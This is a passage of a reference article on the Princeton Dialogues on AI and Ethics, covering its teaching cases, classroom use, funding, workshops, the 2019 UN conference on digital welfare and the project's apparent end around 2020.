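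The main drawback of using fictional cases is that readers can't check anything important. Readers of the schools case get good practice in thinking of other explanations for the higher graduation rate, but no data exist to show which explanation is right. Even the invented numbers are sometimes unclear. The Epimetheus team puts its error rate at around 0.016 percent, but in Sharlach's summary the app is correct 99.84 percent of the time, an error rate ten times as high. At a billion identifications a day, the first rate would produce 160,000 mistakes and the second 1.6 million. If the product were real, a student could look for the right figure.

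Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Fairness* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, covers nearly the same problem as *Hiring by Machine* but uses a real company. It describes Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon tried to make the program neutral to such terms, but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in some other way, and gave up the project. Students can trace that account back to press reports, but they learn much less about what the people inside Amazon thought. The Princeton cases are probably better for practice in moral argument, but they are poor evidence of how often such problems occur or how real companies respond.

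### Use in teaching

Several instructors have used the cases. A computer science course at Pomona College in California assigned them in 2022 and again in 2025. According to Pomona College's *Assignment 02*, groups of four choose a case from a short summary and guess what ethical issues it might raise. They then read the case individually, stopping at each discussion question to talk it over. Afterward they walk a teaching assistant through their answers, which the assistant grades "Nailed It" or "Not Yet". The *Ethics and AI Assignment* for the course CS152 is very similar, but also has students consider what ethical problems their own final projects could raise. Both assignments use the cases much as the project's organizers intended.

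A data science course at the U.S. Naval Academy assigned the school and sound cases in 2024, according to its *SD 212 Spring 2024 / Notes* (2024), and the school and diabetes cases a year later. In both years, the course instructed students to skip the discussion questions within the school case's story, although the project considered such interruptions one of its five principles.

The cases also reached people outside the classroom. Yamamura's *Professional Ethics in Action Exercises* adapts the hiring case into a short worksheet and adds a question about who is responsible for ensuring good data. A public European catalogue of AI resources lists the whole set in an entry last updated in November 2023 (AI4Europe's *Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics Case Studies*), though the listing doesn't show that anyone taught the cases.

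Several teachers have used the cases over several years, but there appears to be no published study of what students learn from them or whether they improve anyone's reasoning. The project's methodology says that the discussion questions "typically produce robust discussions", but this is an organizer's impression of the discussions and doesn't address any lasting effect.

Other projects have done somewhat more to find out whether their cases work. Kelly Joyce and Kris Unsworth interviewed computer scientists and engineers about the problems they faced for a set of cases on the ethics of algorithms, funded by the National Science Foundation. According to the Online Ethics Center, their team then tried a case in multiple classrooms and revised it using feedback from instructors and students. Such testing can make a case clearer and more engaging, but it doesn't measure whether students later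 make better decisions.

In an interview for Pondering AI, *Ethics for Engineers with Steven Kelts*, Kelts said that multiple studies suggest ethics teaching may not change students' judgments or behavior. He agreed with the interviewer that such teaching often gives students more sophisticated arguments for what they already believe, and cited research by Tania Lombrozo, Kerem Oktar and others on an ethics class at Princeton. The research was not about the Dialogues' cases, but a case that gives every side a good argument could easily have the same result unless the teacher presses students to argue against their first answer.

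## Funding, events and how long the project ran

The Dialogues' two home centers funded the project, along with the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative (the AI Initiative), a fund based at Harvard and MIT. Only the AI Initiative made a grant specifically for this kind of work. Neither center seems to have published a budget, so the total cost is unknown.

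### The centers and the MacArthur Foundation

On its website, the project thanks UCHV and CITP for their "generous support" and names no outside funder (Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics). Most of this support was probably salaries, since the organizers held posts at the centers. UCHV's backing for Zevenbergen's position is the clearest example.

In 2017 the MacArthur Foundation gave CITP $750,000 over five years, according to *Princeton University*, the foundation's list of its grants to the university. The grant was general support for the whole center, although the foundation linked it to CITP's growing work on AI and public policy. That description fits the separate policy initiative CITP launched in October 2017 at least as well as it fits the Dialogues.

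The only clear link between this money and the project is the public conference of March 10, 2018, which CITP credited MacArthur with sponsoring. The foundation does not break down the grant, so the Dialogues may have received only the cost of a one-day conference or much more, but counting the whole $750,000 as project funding would be a mistake.

### The AI Initiative's grant

The AI Initiative's money had a much narrower purpose. In August 2018 the initiative's director, Tim Hwang, announced $200,000 for Princeton. Hwang said the grant would support researchers while they wrote a new set of cases for release in 2019, and pay for workshops where people from industry would help refine the cases.

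The fund itself was far larger, having raised $26 million by 2017, according to a 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth for the research firm Caribou Digital. The investor Reid Hoffman and Luminate, a philanthropic organization founded by The Omidyar Group, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation $1 million. The Miami Foundation managed the money and later commissioned the evaluation.

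The AI Initiative chose its grantees in three ways. It gave annual grants totaling about $14.5 million to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, which anchored the fund. It awarded another $8.1 million through 29 "network grants", whose recipients Hwang and the two anchors sought through their own contacts. In 2019, it gave $750,000 to projects on AI and the news through an open call. Princeton's grant was almost certainly a fairly small network grant.

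The fund awarded its network grants quickly and without a very formal process, an approach the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset", so Princeton probably did not have to beat rival proposals in an open competition. The grant shows that a well-connected funder thought highly of the two centers, but not that it had compared their plan with many others.

### What the grant produced

Etulain and colleagues put the Princeton grant at $201,840, so Hwang probably rounded the figure. They say it funded workshops to develop case studies, workshops on human rights, a conference with the United Nations, six fictional cases and a graduate seminar.

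Four of the six cases came out three months before Hwang announced the grant, so it cannot have funded all six. CITP might have received some of the money earlier, but Hwang described the grant as a way to "expand" work the center had already done. At most, it paid for the last two cases and some revisions, and the fifth case was probably already well under way.

Hwang had promised new cases for 2019, but the evaluators' bibliography dates all six to 2018, and the three that the project planned for 2019 apparently never came out. The project therefore seems to have fallen short on the main promise of the grant. It did better on workshops, and it also held the UN conference, which Hwang had not mentioned.

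The sources are less clear about the graduate seminar. Etulain and colleagues, citing an interim report CITP submitted in January 2019, describe a seminar in which 20 students helped the Dialogues team test some of the cases. Zevenbergen told them in December 2021 that the project's sessions had "led to" a graduate seminar with many students, and that the university was considering a formal class. He may have been referring partly to the AI ethics seminar that Zimmermann taught in 2019–20. The evaluators found that most of the courses and training programs the fund had supported no longer seemed to be available, and said that several other universities now taught the subject.

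Zevenbergen also said that several students had changed direction after their degrees and now worked in the field. This is the most direct claim that the project changed anyone's career. But Zevenbergen was an organizer and gave no names or numbers, and students who sign up for a seminar on AI ethics may already be considering such work.

He also gave the example of a Princeton staff member whom Facebook hired to continue exploring topics from the workshops. He very likely meant Bakalar, although the evaluators do not name the person. They present the hire as a collaboration between academia and industry, which is generous, because a university loses a researcher's expertise when a company hires her.

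According to the evaluation, seven of the fund's 39 grantees reported no impact beyond outputs such as papers and prototypes. Etulain and colleagues do not name the seven, so it is unclear whether Princeton is one of them. They also do not include Princeton in their examples of grantees that informed policy makers or changed a policy. They list the UN conference only as an output, though it might have qualified as informing policy makers. They relied heavily on what grantees told them, and only 8 of the 37 they surveyed replied, although they also interviewed 25 grantees. A grantee that reported little could easily look less effective than it was.

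### The run of events

Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics lists nine events over a little more than two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6, 2017 | First closed workshop on ethics and AI |
| December 5, 2017 | Narayanan's talk on bias in machine learning, "Data as a Mirror of Society" |
| March 9, 2018 | Second closed workshop |
| March 10, 2018 | Public conference on AI and ethics |
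| April 30, 2018 | "Mini-retreat" to take stock of "the ethics side" |
| October 18–19, 2018 | Workshop on AI ethics and bioethics |
| November 8–9, 2018 | Workshop with the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab |
| April 12, 2019 | Conference with the UN on social protection |
| November 22–23, 2019 | Workshop on algorithms in democratic institutions |

The list leaves out the lunch talk at which Bakalar and Zevenbergen presented sample cases. Sharlach also mentions workshops on criminal justice and a joint conference with Stanford in fall 2018, but neither appears on the list under a recognizable title. The joint event with Harvard that she mentions alongside the conference is clearly the November workshop. No exact date, program or list of speakers for the Stanford conference has turned up.

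The conference on March 10, 2018, was open to anyone who registered (Princeton CITP, 2018). Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the keynote. One panel covered the international side of AI ethics and the other covered its "democratic frontiers". Participants also met in small groups.

CITP wanted the conference to build on the case studies, which mostly follow the choices of a single team or organization, and take up the wider social effects of AI. One of the conference's two main themes was "moral imperialism". The organizers' announcement did not define the term, which usually means imposing one society's values on another. A company does something like this if it applies one country's ideas about privacy or free speech to users everywhere.

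### Is AI ethics just bioethics again?

Princeton CITP's *AI Ethics* (2018) sets out three questions for the October 2018 workshop. Does AI raise new ethical problems, or does AI ethics "merely rehash" dilemmas that older fields have addressed? What can AI ethics learn from other kinds of practical ethics, such as bioethics? How far can people use existing ethical and political theories to assess AI?

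These questions were awkward for a project that would soon say it hoped to build a new field. If the problems are old, companies and governments mainly need people who know the existing arguments, and a separate field might waste effort rediscovering them. But training in medical ethics could mislead people if the problems are new, by making an unfamiliar situation look familiar.

The project's own diabetes case gives some support to each side. It suggests that the principles of bioethics carry over to AI better than its institutions do. The patients complained about paternalism and consent, which have been standard topics in bioethics for decades. But the hospital's ethics board approved the study only once, and a single approval is poorly suited to software that may work differently next month.

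Attendance was by invitation, and the only planned result was a list of literature drawn from the conversations. CITP wrote its notice before the event, so the notice doesn't show what the participants concluded. The event's length is uncertain because CITP scheduled one afternoon, October 18, while the project's website lists two days.

On March 25, 2019, steering committee members Zimmermann and Zevenbergen published "AI Ethics: Seven Traps" on CITP's blog, Freedom to Tinker. They argued that many discussions of AI ethics include no ethicists, and that mistaken ideas about ethics had spread as a result. One such idea is that ethics is only about fairness, which can conflict with privacy, accuracy or people's freedom to choose for themselves. Another is that ethics can be reduced to a checklist. Their example was a draft by the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had an assessment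 list with ten fixed goals. A developer can complete such a list once and move on, even if new problems appear later.

Zimmermann and Zevenbergen also thought that some choices are clearly wrong and some are better than others, even where nobody can identify the best one. They rejected both the relativist view that no moral answer is better than another, which makes argument pointless, and the opposite assumption that there must be one right answer and any remaining disagreement is a failure. Their position is a good defense of case studies that end in questions, because a discussion can rule out bad options without settling on one solution.

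Of the seven traps the two authors described, the "myopia trap" is the most relevant to the bioethics workshop. It is the assumption that the trade-offs people find in one setting will recur in others. The authors thought this unlikely because "artificial intelligence" covers many technologies with many uses. If they are right, lessons from medicine may help with a diabetes app but be much less useful for a hiring program. They admitted that they had stated the traps in an extreme form, so the post is not evidence of how many people held these views. They promised a more detailed white paper, but it is unclear whether they published one.

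### The workshop with Harvard and MIT

The November 2018 workshop came closest to what Hwang had promised. Ten organizations, which the hosts did not name, attended the closed-door meeting at the Berkman Klein Center, according to the center's *Challenges Forum Workshop on AI and Ethics, November 2018* (2018). It was part of a series in which large companies, startups and nonprofits could talk with researchers about ethical problems they had met while building or using AI.

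Afterward, the Berkman Klein Center said it was working with some of the participants on public case studies. These may have overlapped with the three cases that Princeton announced for spring 2019, although neither institution said they were the same. If they overlapped, companies' reluctance to disclose their problems could help explain why the Princeton cases did not appear, but this is a guess.

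### The UN conference on social protection

CITP organized the April 2019 conference with Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University who was then the UN's special rapporteur (an independent expert) on extreme poverty and human rights. The conference was part of his consultation for a report on how governments use digital technology in social protection, which includes welfare, disability and health benefits. Its two panels covered the human right to social protection and the right to an effective remedy when a government violates someone's rights. According to Princeton CITP's *CITP/UN Conference* (2019), the panelists included a public policy manager from Google and Robert Spano of the European Court of Human Rights. A long discussion followed each panel.

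Felten and Alston opened the day with different speeches. Princeton University's *Panelists tell UN expert that artificial intelligence offers promise and peril* (2019) reports that Felten acknowledged the risks but warned against losing sight of "tremendous gains". He said AI could help researchers separate causes from coincidences and so show which programs reduce poverty. Alston thought the record so far was poor. He said that governments tended to use new technology to narrow access to benefits, and that people in AI mentioned human rights "as a veneer to provide some legitimacy and not as a framework". He also worried that power was passing from the state to large technology companies.

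The sharpest disagreement was over what to compare an algorithm with. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that it should be compared with the officials who make the decisions now. Van Veen and Zevenbergen published his contribution in *Conference on Social Protection by Artificial Intelligence*. The US Social Security Administration has more than a thousand people judging disability claims. Among the 15 busiest judges in one Dallas office, approval rates ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Studies had also suggested for decades that some Black applicants fared worse than white ones. An algorithm could improve on this without being perfect, and Coglianese thought its biases might be easier to correct than people's.

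If the Dallas judges had broadly similar cases, differences that large are hard to defend, and Coglianese is right that critics of AI should take them seriously. But consistency is only part of what matters, since an algorithm that refused nearly everyone would also be very consistent. Jennifer Raso, a law professor at the University of Alberta, said that a perfectly transparent process does not help people much if the benefits are too low to live on. She also saw the new systems as the latest of many tools that discourage people from applying and make it harder for front-line staff to help them. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, said that whether to use the technology at all remains a political decision.

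Coglianese's argument for automation is strongest where officials are trying to apply reasonable rules but doing it unevenly. It is much weaker where the government mainly wants to save money, which van Veen and Zevenbergen thought was usually the case.

Jonathan McCully and Nani Jansen Reventlow of the Digital Freedom Fund discussed the problem of remedies. People need someone to hold responsible, but agencies and companies can blame the software for a decision. Some people never learn that software was involved, and those who challenge a decision may face a higher standard of proof because the algorithm seems objective.

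The UN published the report (Alston 2019, *Extreme poverty and human rights*) on October 11, 2019. NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia* quotes its warning of governments "stumbling zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia". The conference gave the project its clearest connection to a policy document, but the conference's influence on the report is hard to judge because Alston was already critical in April and the consultation had other parts. Bergman also built a podcast series on AI and human rights around the conference, which reached some people who had not attended.

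The event was somewhat loosely connected to the Dialogues. Zevenbergen helped organize it and led the closing session with Christiaan van Veen, Alston's adviser on technology. But CITP did not use the project's name in its program, and UCHV was not a host. The discussion was mostly about law and public administration, with little of the moral philosophy that had set the project apart from CITP's other work on AI.

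### The last workshop

Zimmermann was the academic organizer of a UCHV research workshop in November 2019, "The Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Democratic Institutions". Its premise was that computer scientists and applied ethicists were already debating algorithms, but political philosophers had paid them much less attention, even though the systems raised questions about equality, power and accountability that political philosophers had long studied.

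The nine speakers included Zimmermann, the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Regina Rini, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman and the political theorist Rob Reich. All nine came from universities, and none was a computer scientist. This was the last event the Dialogues listed, and it was mainly a meeting of philosophers and lawyers, which may have suited its subject. The project had begun two years earlier by bringing philosophers together with machine learning specialists, at an event that greatly impressed Felten.

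### When the project ended

The Dialogues probably ended as an organized project around the end of 2019 or during 2020, though neither center appears to have announced it. UCHV's annual review for 2019–20 described the project, but that academic year includes the November workshop, so the review doesn't prove any later activity. By the end of 2020, several of the organizers had moved on. The pandemic would have made further workshops difficult from March 2020, but the project had already gone more than three months without a listed event.

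It is hard to tell from the grants when the Dialogues ended. The AI Initiative operated until 2022, but Princeton may have spent its share of the money well before then. MacArthur's five-year grant also ran until about 2022, but it supported CITP as a whole, so it would have continued whether or not the Dialogues did. In 2024 the foundation gave the center another $750,000 over three years. Its description of CITP's programs at that point does not mention the Dialogues. It covers fellowships, a technology policy clinic and the Digital Witness Lab, which builds tools to track what happens inside social media platforms.

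The Dialogues have no clear successor. The MacArthur Foundation lists "data science, AI, and society" as one of CITP's three main research areas, so the center kept working on the subject. Zimmermann also wrote for its blog about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But neither center seems to have presented this work as a continuation of the Dialogues. The formal class that Zevenbergen mentioned in 2021 was still only under discussion.

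The website was still online in 2026, more than six years after the project's activity ended. The newest entry on its "Recent Events" page is the November 2019 workshop. Teachers can still download the six cases from the site.
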